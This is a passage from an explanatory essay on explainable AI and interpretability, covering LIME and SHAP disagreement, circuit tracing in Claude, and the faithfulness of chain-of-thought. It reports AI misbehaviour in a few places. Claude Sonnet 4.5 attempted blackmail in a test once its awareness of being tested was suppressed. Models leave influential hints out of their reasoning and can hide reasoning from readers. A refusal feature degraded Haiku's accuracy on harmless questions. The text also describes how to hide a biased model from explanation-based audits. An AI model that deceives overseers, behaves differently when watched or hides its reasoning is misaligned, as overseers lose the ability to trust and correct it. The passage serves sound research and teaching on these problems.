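LIME and SHAP gave different figures for the same debt in the loan example, though both ranked missed payments first. In real use, methods often disagree about the ranking too. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One interviewee described a loan refusal where one method counted a bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it against.

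The team then measured how often this happens. They applied LIME, a version of SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how much the prediction changes when an input changes very slightly. The data covered criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs.

For a network that rated defendants using seven factors, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the factors in partly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger on the loan data, which had 20 factors, and it was at least as strong for neural networks as for a simple statistical model. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words.

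For photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked the importance of patches similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no correlation. But the correlation between two of the gradient methods, which score single pixels, was 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to about two dozen machine learning practitioners and researchers, and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. If specialists choose this way, a loan officer with two conflicting charts is unlikely to choose better.

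The methods can disagree without any of them having miscalculated. In the loan example, 0.20 and 0.24 are both correct answers to slightly different questions. The harm comes when a bank reports either number as "the importance of your debt", because the applicant can't know that another reasonable method would have ranked her problems differently.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes how developers can train a model so that explanation methods disagree less about its predictions. The bank would then have fewer conflicting explanations to deal with, but methods that agree can still be wrong.

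### Pictures that look right whatever the network has learned

For images, an explanation is usually a saliency map, a copy of the picture that highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested several methods for making such maps, all of which use gradients from inside the network. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, one layer after another, starting nearest the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change beyond recognition.

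Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change, so those methods passed. Other methods were harder to judge. With Integrated Gradients, the positive and negative contributions were thoroughly scrambled, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph.

Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a network could memorise them but learn nothing that helped with new pictures. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, where a person would expect the highlighting to be. The researchers compared the worst performers to an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and uses no trained network. People find a map of a bird's outline convincing because they can see that the bird is what matters, whether or not the network used it.

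Researchers disagree about how widely this result applies. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that it depends on the task. On pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed a modified test. Methods may therefore fail the original test partly because its pictures contain only one thing to highlight. Neither paper tested LIME or SHAP. On either paper's findings, a lay person cannot tell from a sensible-looking map alone whether the network used the part of the picture that the map highlights.

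### A biased model that looks fair

The failures so far were accidental, but *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how a dishonest company could cause one on purpose. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial variants of real cases, and many of those variants don't resemble any real person. For example, filling a gap in one applicant's file with another applicant's data may create a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. A company can train a program to recognise such cases.

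The company then combines two models, using the biased model for cases that look real and a harmless one for cases that look artificial. Real applicants face discrimination, while LIME and SHAP mostly examine the harmless model.

The researchers built such systems with data on defendants, on crime in American communities and on German loan applicants. In the loan system, the hidden model decided purely by gender, and the harmless one used the size of the loan payments relative to income. The other hidden models decided purely by race. LIME and SHAP produced innocuous explanations for these biased systems. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence, but an auditor could more simply count real approvals by gender, which would expose the bias because the biased model has to decide the real cases. Wachter and colleagues likewise expected large-scale statistics to uncover systematic bias better than explanations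 of individual decisions.

### What the shares can never reveal

Better software could fix some of these problems. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that others come from the way attribution methods work. The theorem covers methods that are "complete" and "linear". Complete means that the shares add up to the difference between this prediction and the average or baseline prediction. Linear means that if a model adds up separate effects, each factor's share depends only on its own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.

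The theorem applies to any moderately rich class of models, including neural networks. It shows that someone who has only the shares from such a method cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing about how the prediction would change if a factor changed. This includes whether more debt would raise or lower this applicant's risk, and whether small changes in debt would affect it at all.

A model whose only input factor is debt shows why. Completeness forces debt's share to equal the prediction minus the average, say 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. In one such network, the risk may still be rising at this applicant's level of debt, while in another it may have just passed a peak, so that slightly more debt would lower it. The share is 0.50 in both because it depends on the height of the curve at that point, not its slope. Linearity extends the argument to models with many factors.

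People do draw the conclusions that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain patient entry requirements had no effect on the trial's survival results. In general, a Shapley value of zero doesn't imply that a factor has no effect, and a positive value doesn't imply that raising the factor raises the prediction.

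The theorem is about the worst case, and a user who knows more about the model may do better. But the researchers also found that the methods often failed on average, both in a family of simple mathematical models and in experiments on eight standard datasets.

Despite the theorem, the shares are still correct as accounting, and most attribution methods do identify each factor's effect in linear models. Plain gradients give the right answer for very small changes. For larger changes, the researchers recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. For example, a bank can test whether less debt would help by entering lower debts and looking at the predictions. Counterfactual searches work this way, so the theorem does not undermine counterfactual explanations.

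*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes another limit, which applies when factors carry much the same information, as many do in lending. Suppose income and monthly spending rise and fall together. Training may produce one network that relies mainly on income and another, equally accurate, that relies mainly on spending. A ranking that is faithful to each network must put income first for one and spending first for the other, so it can't also be stable, meaning the same for both. The paper proves, with a computer-checked proof, that no method can be both faithful and stable if it ranks every pair of factors. Switching to another version of SHAP won't help, because the proof doesn't depend on how a method calculates its ranking. A bank can still report that the two factors are tied.

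The applicant would notice this if the bank retrained its network. The bank might give her income as the reason in a March letter and her spending in a June letter, though nothing about her had changed and the predictions were as accurate as before.

Other recent work clarifies what a given explanation means. "SHAP" now covers a family of methods that differ in how they fill in missing factors, how they estimate the shares and whether they account for related factors. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) classifies these variants and offers a checklist of what to report. If a bank followed it, an auditor could at least repeat the calculation. The work of 2025 and 2026 has therefore added a proposed defence, clearer reporting and another proof of what attribution can't do, but it hasn't overcome the limits set by Bilodeau's theorem.

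### Rudin's case for doing without the black box

Cynthia Rudin thinks this whole approach is a mistake when the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she defines an explanation as a separate model that imitates the black box, and argues that such explanations "must be wrong". If the imitation matched the original on every case, people could use the simple imitation instead. An imperfect imitation that agrees with the network in 90 percent of cases is wrong in the other 10 percent, and a person with a single case can't tell whether the explanation is right for it.

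Rudin argues that even a model that perfectly imitates another's predictions can explain them wrongly, because it may use different factors. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model that imitated COMPAS using race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. If so, the explanation "because you are black" would give a defendant a false account of the calculation, though the prediction might still be unfair to him for other reasons.

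She proposes using an interpretable model from the start. A model with three rules, which uses only age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial program that needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1 percent of those, about 73 percent of defendants will have at least one error in their file. A judge can check every step of the three-rule model and see what it leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current charge.

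Rudin calls it a myth that models that people can read must be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful items in a table, she finds that simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well. On a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods' performance differed by at most 1 percent. The predictions improved because the team could read the model, spot errors in the data and fix them.

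Rudin's view still has supporters. Guillaud (2026), in *Interprétable plutôt qu’explicable*, quotes the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who writes that nobody has resolved her dilemma. He suggests that lawmakers could require interpretable models wherever they perform as well as black boxes. He thinks the obstacle is commercial, since nobody will pay for a short list of conditions they could apply in their head.

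But the dilemma only affects explanations that try to stand in for the whole model. "We would have approved your loan if your debt had been at a typical level" is completely true of the network in the example, and the bank can confirm it by running the network once more. It doesn't make the network unnecessary, because it covers only one applicant and one change. This partial explanation may be all the applicant needs to decide what to do next, but it won't satisfy an auditor looking for discrimination, as the law students' results showed.

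Rudin's practical advice is more convincing than her dilemma. For loans, bail and many medical scores, the inputs fit in a table, and a lender has little excuse for using a network it can't explain before trying a model it can. Her claim is about what usually happens, so some lenders will find that the network predicts defaults better. They would have to show that the improvement justifies giving up a model that applicants and loan officers can check.

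Rudin's argument is weakest for text and images. A photograph contains millions of numbers that mean nothing individually, and no short list of rules about pixels can reliably tell a husky from a wolf. Nobody has a list of rules that can write a letter or summarise a contract either. She accepts that networks have a large advantage in computer vision, and hopes to build some interpretability into them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes one attempt, an image network whose maps do change when its parameters are randomised.

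People who use chatbots therefore still depend on explanations produced after the answer. Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, adapts LIME to language models by removing words from a prompt, measuring how much the answers change, and colouring the words that made the most difference. If a chatbot wrongly states that a contract has no exit clause, this could show the user that the answer depended on the word "binding" in their question, but not how the model used that word to reach its answer.

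## Can specialists trace a single answer through a large language model?

Removing words from a prompt can show that an answer depends on a particular word. To learn what the model did with that word, researchers have to follow the activations inside the network from one layer to the next. Anthropic published a method for doing this for single predictions in two companion papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and tests it mostly on a small language model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic's customers were using at the time.

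The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the internal features that led the model from one prompt to its next word. The toy network that rated borrowers has a very small attribution graph. The strength of each link is the input or activation at its start multiplied by the weight along it. For the first borrower, the missed-payments input of 0.9 is multiplied by a weight of 2, which adds 1.8 to the first neuron, and income subtracts 0.4. Adding the constant of 0.1 gives the neuron an activation of 1.5. The link to the output has a weight of 0.8, so the neuron adds 1.2 to the output. Through this neuron, missed payments raised the predicted risk and income lowered it slightly.

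Nobody could read a diagram of every neuron in a language model this way. The Anthropic researchers also believed that single neurons mix unrelated concepts, a view Cammarata now rejects, so they replaced the neurons with something easier to label.

### How researchers draw the graph

Ameisen and colleagues start by training a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's neurons. The largest one for Haiku has 30 million units. Training pushes it to reproduce the output of the neurons in every layer while keeping as few units active as possible. In symbols, it minimises

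Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ × (penalty for active units)

where y is the output of the neurons in one layer, ŷ is the imitation, and the sum covers all the layers. A larger λ means fewer active units and a worse imitation. In the largest version for Haiku, an average of 235 units are active for each word or piece of a word. Because so few can be active at once, many of them come to respond to one recognisable concept, and these are the internal features in the graph. Researchers label each feature by reading the passages of text that activate it most strongly.

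Running by itself, the best imitation of the 18-layer model picked the same next word as the original on only half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts where the original picked the right word but gave it a probability of 80 percent or less.

To explain the model's answer to one prompt, the researchers therefore correct the replacement. They run the prompt through the original model, record its activations, and add to each layer of the replacement the difference between those activations and its own. These corrections appear in the graph as "error nodes", which affect the answer but which nobody can interpret. The researchers also copy the original's attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier words to later ones, without trying to explain it. The corrected replacement then gives the same output as the original on that prompt. Because the corrections force this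 match, it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

A program then calculates the links, multiplying activations by weights as in the borrower's case. Even a short prompt can have millions of links, so the program prunes the graph to the features and links that contribute most to the answer. This typically removes about nine nodes in ten. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links may still remain, so researchers group related features by hand. When the 18-layer model completed an acronym for the fictional National Digital Analytics Group, three features responded to the word "Digital" in slightly different ways. Only the letter D mattered for the acronym, so the team treated the three as one. The team tried to automate the grouping, but no method worked well enough.

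The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers suppress a group of features in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the results, which kept them from adjusting the groups to fit.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". A person would probably reach that answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. But a model trained on a huge amount of text might have memorised a similar sentence.

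In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate features that make the model more likely to name a capital. Both lines lead to features that promote the word "Austin". The team then intervened in the real model:

| Change inside Haiku | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress the "Dallas" features | Capitals of other states |
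| Suppress the features for naming a capital | Something that is not a capital |
| Replace the "Texas" features with "California" features | Sacramento |

The California features came from running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. Swapping them in gave the best evidence for the two-step account, because a model that had only memorised a sentence about Dallas would not be expected to answer "Sacramento". The team repeated the swap with other places. When the substitute was not an American state, the team sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly to change the answer.

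The other tests showed that the two lines are largely separate. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and suppressing "capital" did the reverse. The way the researchers made the changes guaranteed that some results of this kind would agree with the graph, so the researchers give most weight to the effect on the answer itself.

Miller found that people who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind, and these tests can explain an answer against more than one alternative. Haiku said "Austin" instead of "Sacramento" because the Texas features were active, and instead of a word that isn't a capital because of the features for naming a capital.

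The graph also contains direct links from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas, so Haiku used a shortcut as well as the two-step route. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel routes in almost every prompt they investigated. They also found a feature that made "Austin" less likely just when it was about to be the answer. They suspect that features like this adjust the model's confidence, but they aren't sure.

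Tracing can also find causes that changing the input would not reveal. Haiku was given a line of verse ending in "grab it" and completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, though the researchers had expected Haiku to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, Haiku wrote a different line ending in "habit". The team found features for planned words in about half of the poems it studied.

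### How much of the computation a graph covers

These examples are cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That is their own judgement of a vague standard, and they say it is hard to measure precisely. They also describe their published accounts as "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications", which cover only a small fraction of what the model did.

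Explaining each word of a reply also takes a long time. A trained person can often spot the main mechanism in a graph in ten minutes and understand the overall picture in an hour or two. With the tests, the work takes several hours for a prompt of a few dozen words. Reading a graph for every word of a 300-word reply would take 300 to 600 hours, before any tests. In practice a researcher would study only the few words that matter, but would first have to work out which ones they are.

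Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much a graph explains. The completeness score is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from features or words of the prompt rather than error nodes, with more influential nodes counting for more. For the 18-layer model it was 0.80, so about a fifth of the input was unexplained. The replacement score was 0.61. It is stricter because it counts only influence that someone can trace all the way from the answer back to the words of the prompt, and gaps accumulate along that chain. For example, if a fifth of the input is unexplained at each of two stages, only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the influence can be traced through both.

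Pruning makes the graph easier to read but lowers these scores. In another acronym example, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. Pruning at the standard setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and harsher pruning left 27 nodes and a score of 0.58. The diagrams in the papers show only a handful of labelled boxes and leave out still more. The researchers chose not to score these diagrams because they deliberately omit dull but necessary features, such as one that indicates that a prompt is about mathematics.

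Neither score measures whether the graph is faithful to the original model, since a replacement could account for most of the influence by a different route. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing features in the original and comparing the effects on other features with the graph's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72 out of a possible 1. When they made the same changes in the corrected replacement and in the original, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable about short chains and broad outlines than about long chains and details.

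### What the graphs miss

The graphs show the model moving information from one word to another, but not why. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but omits the obvious reason, that "Sally" followed "Aunt" earlier in the text.

The same gap is more serious in a multiple-choice question. Haiku was asked whether the Second World War ended in 1776, 1945 or 1865, and correctly chose option B. The graph linked this answer to the text after the letter B, but not to anything that identified 1945 as the right year, so it explains almost nothing about why the model chose that option. Ameisen and colleagues found their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases because attention was missing from them.

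Error nodes can also hide the whole explanation. In one test, Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitalization. Features related to refusal were active, but nearly everything on the scrambled words was an error node, so the team could not trace what had activated those features. The transcoder had been trained on little text like this, which is unfortunate because people are especially likely to want an explanation when a prompt is unusual.

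A feature can also matter because it stayed inactive, but by default the graphs show only active features. In the toy network, the second neuron outputs zero for the first borrower, so the graph omits it. Without the missed payments, its activation would have been 0.6, which would have lowered the output by 0.72. The risk score is high partly because the missed payments kept this neuron inactive.

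In Haiku, features that represent being unable to answer are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model made something up, researchers need to know why those features were inactive. The researchers found these features by comparing questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan with questions about an invented person, Michael Batkin. This worked because they already had an idea of what to look for among tens of millions of inactive features.

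The labels given to features can also be incomplete or wrong. One of the "Texas" features in the Dallas example responds to the state's law and government, which the label omits. When the team studied addition, it could check each feature against every pair of small numbers, and found that it had mislabelled many features by relying on text examples alone. No such check exists for most subjects. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) describes how a feature that researchers had labelled "God" could respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text unconnected to religion.

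### Can several explanations fit the same answer?

More than one graph may pass the same tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), by Méloux and colleagues, raises this objection using a term from statistics, where a model is "identifiable" if only one set of parameters is compatible with the data. They found that explanations of neural networks are often not identifiable. Several circuits (parts of a network that carry out a task) could reproduce the same behaviour without error, and one circuit could have several valid interpretations.

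For example, suppose a network computes the same result in two separate groups of neurons and averages them. Either group alone gives the right output, so a researcher could present either as the explanation. A single neuron can also have more than one interpretation. Suppose a neuron is on only when both its inputs are on. It computes "and" if we read "on" as yes, but "or" if we read "off" as yes, because it is off whenever at least one input is off.

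Researchers can test competing explanations by intervening in the network, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they swapped Texas for California. This eliminates many wrong explanations, because two accounts that agree about the normal answer may disagree about what happens after a swap. But Méloux and colleagues found cases where several different algorithms passed tests of this kind perfectly, so more than one explanation may remain.

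Some of the rival circuits may also be equally real. Haiku has both a two-step route and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, and an account that includes both is better than one that includes only one. But including both doesn't help when there are two incompatible interpretations of the same route.

To address the problem of incompatible readings, researchers can require an explanation to pass several kinds of test instead of one. Méloux and colleagues point to an existing framework for this, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), proposes another with five dimensions. Agreeing on such standards would at least stop researchers from choosing the test that favours their explanation.

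The objection matters less to a user who wants to know what would change an answer, because any account that predicts this correctly will do. A judge who asks for the actual reason needs to know that a rival account wouldn't do just as well. In the Dallas case, the tests make pure memorisation very unlikely, but they don't establish that "Texas", as this transcoder divides up the activations, is the model's own unit of computation. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams that mapped the features of the same model got different results. Retraining a sparse autoencoder, a close relative of the transcoder, from a different random start can also produce different features, which Barez and colleagues list among the method's known failures.

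### How far tracing had come by late 2026

People outside Anthropic can now draw and test these graphs. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 2025) announced the release of the company's software for use on models whose parameters are public, including the small Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. A website lets visitors enter a prompt and explore the resulting graph. Outsiders can't draw these graphs for Claude, because its parameters are secret.

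Researchers have also begun to explain attention. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Haiku 129 questions with two options each, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would use the answer to do harm, it got 48.1 percent right, about the same as guessing. Attention depends on how features at the current word combine with features at earlier words. The team found that a refusal feature at one of these positions combined with harm-detection features at the other, which kept attention away from the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature alone brought accuracy back to 93 percent. The graphs of March 2025 couldn't have shown this mechanism, but these questions are far simpler than most of what people ask a chatbot.

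Labelling features takes much of the time, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models for that step. For newer models and longer texts, Anthropic has also turned to lighter methods that pick out concepts inside the model without mapping all the links between them. One is the Jacobian lens, released in July 2026. It estimates which words the activations in the middle of a network would make the model more likely to produce later.

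The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* describes tests much like the Texas swap. In one, Claude was asked how many legs an animal has, internally identified the animal as a spider, and answered "8". When researchers replaced the internal "spider" with "ant", it answered "6". In another test, a single swap of "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, which is good evidence that all four answers depended on the same internal step.

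The lens also worked on a much longer text, a set of emails that gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a chance to blackmail a supervisor. Before the model had written anything, the lens picked up words such as "fake" and "fictional". When researchers disabled these, the model attempted blackmail in some runs, so its good behaviour depended partly on treating the story as a test. A manager deciding whether to use the model would want to know this, and could understand it without seeing a graph. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) published an improved lens in *Circuits Updates* that finds intermediate steps more reliably, and demonstrated it on an open model with 27 billion parameters. Natural language autoencoders go further and turn activations into sentences.

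If most neurons do have one main function, as Cammarata argues, researchers could trace an answer through the model's own neurons instead of through a replacement model that might work differently. But in 2025, Ameisen and colleagues found that graphs built from neurons did clearly worse than graphs built from features. Cammarata's audit of what individual neurons mean does not overturn that finding, because he did not measure how well the neurons explain whole answers.

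Two of the leading teams have given up complete understanding as their main goal. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's team had moved over the previous year towards more immediately useful work, such as catching bad behaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning and finding its cause. Google DeepMind's team had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Both teams still look inside models, but to answer particular questions. This suits most stakeholders, who rarely need a map of the whole computation.

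### A bank tries it out

Analysts at Barclays have tried related methods on financial tasks. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find features in Google's open language model Gemma and applied them to trading, sentiment, bias and invented answers. On the older GPT-2, they used one technique to read the model's likely next word at each layer and another to estimate which parts of the network affect the answer. Unlike an attribution graph, these methods don't connect the features into a chain from the prompt to the answer.

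Tatsat and Shater argue that methods such as SHAP can measure the influence of income or debt on a prediction but can't reveal the concepts inside a language model. They hope that looking inside the model will help banks satisfy regulators. But their feature labels come from another AI model, which reads the text that most activates a feature and writes a description such as "references to London". A compliance officer who relied on these labels would have to trust that other model's descriptions.

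The two analysts, who were giving their own views and not the bank's, noted in 2025 that banks had not yet widely adopted the approach. They have continued to work on it, and in October 2026 Risk.net published a podcast about their method for monitoring AI, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026). Specialists inside a bank do this monitoring, and a customer who asks why a chatbot gave her a certain answer would need someone to explain the result to her.

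### The Dallas result for a lay reader

For someone with no training in machine learning, the Dallas result could read:

*"The model connected Dallas with Texas, and then gave the capital of Texas. It also used a more direct link from Dallas to Austin. When researchers replaced 'Texas' with 'California' inside the model, it answered 'Sacramento'."*

Anyone can follow this explanation, and the sentence about California gives the reader some evidence for it. The explanation also includes the shortcut, which a simpler version would leave out.

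But the explanation makes "Texas" sound like a single item in the model, when it is a group of features that researchers selected and named. It doesn't mention the error nodes, or that nobody explained how attention moved "Dallas" to where the model used it. It also doesn't show how much each route contributed, so the reader can't tell whether the shortcut alone would have produced "Austin".

A reader will probably also assume that Haiku answers other questions of this kind in the same way. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere, but say that they can't guarantee it. To be fair to the reader, the explanation needs one more sentence: *"This describes one answer to one question, and for most of the questions the researchers tried, they could not find a satisfying explanation."*

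## Can a model put its own reasons into words?

Most people who want a chatbot to explain an answer ask it. They don't need a specialist, and they can keep asking until they understand. But a language model writes its explanation the way it writes everything else, by predicting likely next words. The explanation may describe how a person would reach the answer, which can be very different from how the model reached it.

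Lindsey and colleagues found a clear mismatch between how Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers and how it said it had added them. Asked to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word, it wrote "95". Asked how it got that, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The attribution graph for "95" shows two parallel paths. One adds something near 36 to something near 60 to get a total of about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the total ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5, but neither path carries a 1.

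Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arose in training because Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, while its method of adding developed separately, and nothing required the two to match. The explanation is plausible, since it would teach a child to add, but it isn't faithful to how Haiku adds. This does no harm with a sum, which anyone can check. It matters more to someone who asks why a chatbot advised against a mortgage, because she may have no other way to judge the advice.

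Haiku wrote its explanation after the answer. Many newer models first write out their steps, called reasoning text or a chain of thought. These steps are more likely to be faithful because they come before the answer and can influence it.

### Hints that go unmentioned

To test reasoning text, researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a planted hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B when given the hint, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation would include it. In experiments of this kind in 2023, Miles Turpin and others found that models followed such cues without including them in their explanations, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*.

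In 2025 Yanda Chen and others gave six kinds of hint to two models that write out their reasoning. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. The texts that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so readers can't assume that a longer explanation is more complete.

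Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 reasoning models whose parameters are public, using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The reasoning text mentioned the hint in between 39.7 percent of these cases (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9 percent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Training method predicted this rate better than model size did. Three ways of deciding what counts as a mention gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same answers.

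Another of Young's comparisons matters more for lay users. A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but in only about 28.6 percent of the final answers. Someone who reads only the final answer will usually miss a reason the model gave in its reasoning text.

Encouragingly, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention planted cues significantly more often than models that answer directly. But in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers planted reasons in the reasoning text itself, such as a sentence about avoiding Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. As the title indicates, these insertions changed the models' answers, and the models did not disclose the influence.

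Planted hints are artificial, and a model might explain ordinary answers better. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in real conversations. In one, a user showed Google's Gemma-3-27B a piece of code that picks a random number. In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma wrote that the code would return a number from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggests the ends of a range, although the code didn't use them that way. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

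Each such investigation cost about one or two dollars. When Karvonen and colleagues applied the method to reasoning models, they found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the visible reasoning text. Some of that text was unfaithful even though no one had planted a hint.

### When the model needs its written steps

Young cites Bowen Baker and others, who argue that reasoning text may still be highly informative for people monitoring a model even when it is not a strictly faithful record. Their argument is most convincing for tasks that a model cannot do without writing the steps down.

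A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only so many calculations in a row before it has to produce the next word. Haiku could add 36 and 59 within that limit, and a model can also pick a hinted option within it. But a model probably can't work out 20 years of savings with a different deposit each year unless it writes down the first year's balance, reads it back to calculate the second, and so on. The written balances are then part of the calculation, so a reader who finds an error in year 7 has probably found why the total is wrong. Hint experiments mostly examine reasoning text on questions where the model has the least need to write out its steps.

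Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written steps by altering those steps. If the answer stays the same, it did not depend on them. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and others cut reasoning text short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. Young reports that the effect varied considerably from task to task.

A model's written steps can leave out a reason even when the model needs those steps to reach its answer. The savings calculation could be correct on every line and still not mention that the model chose a 5 percent interest rate because the user sounded optimistic. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt have also shown that models can encode reasoning in text in ways that human readers don't notice. Reasoning text is therefore better evidence about the steps it contains than about influences it doesn't mention.

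### Does the explanation help anyone predict the model?

Hint tests check for a particular kind of failure. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict the model's next answer. For example, if a model predicts that a patient has heart disease and its explanation stresses his age, an observer should be able to guess the model's prediction for a similar but younger patient.

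They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. The cases came from data on subjects such as health, income and staff turnover, and most pairs differed in one or two details. Five other AI models acted as observers and predicted the second answer, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

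gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 80 percent of the time without the explanation and 84 percent with it, the explanation has corrected 4 of every 20 mistakes, a gain of 20 percent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent, so every model's explanations contained information about how it decided.

But between 5 and 15 percent of explanations were so misleading that all five observers guessed wrong. In one dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Someone reading the first explanation would have had no reason to suspect that sex mattered.

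In the income data, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation. They were no more common when the people differed in sex, race or age, although one might expect the worst explanations where they could conceal an embarrassing bias. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant information.

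It is less clear whether a model has special access to its own reasons. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations were more useful than those written by other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own and each other's behaviour, each was as good at predicting the other as itself. The two studies used different tasks and very different models, so both results may be right.

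People also predict a model's behavior more accurately and more confidently when they read its explanations, according to *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026). Explanations that are faithful in this sense are more useful to a loan officer with hundreds of similar cases than to an applicant with a single refusal.

### Turning activations into sentences

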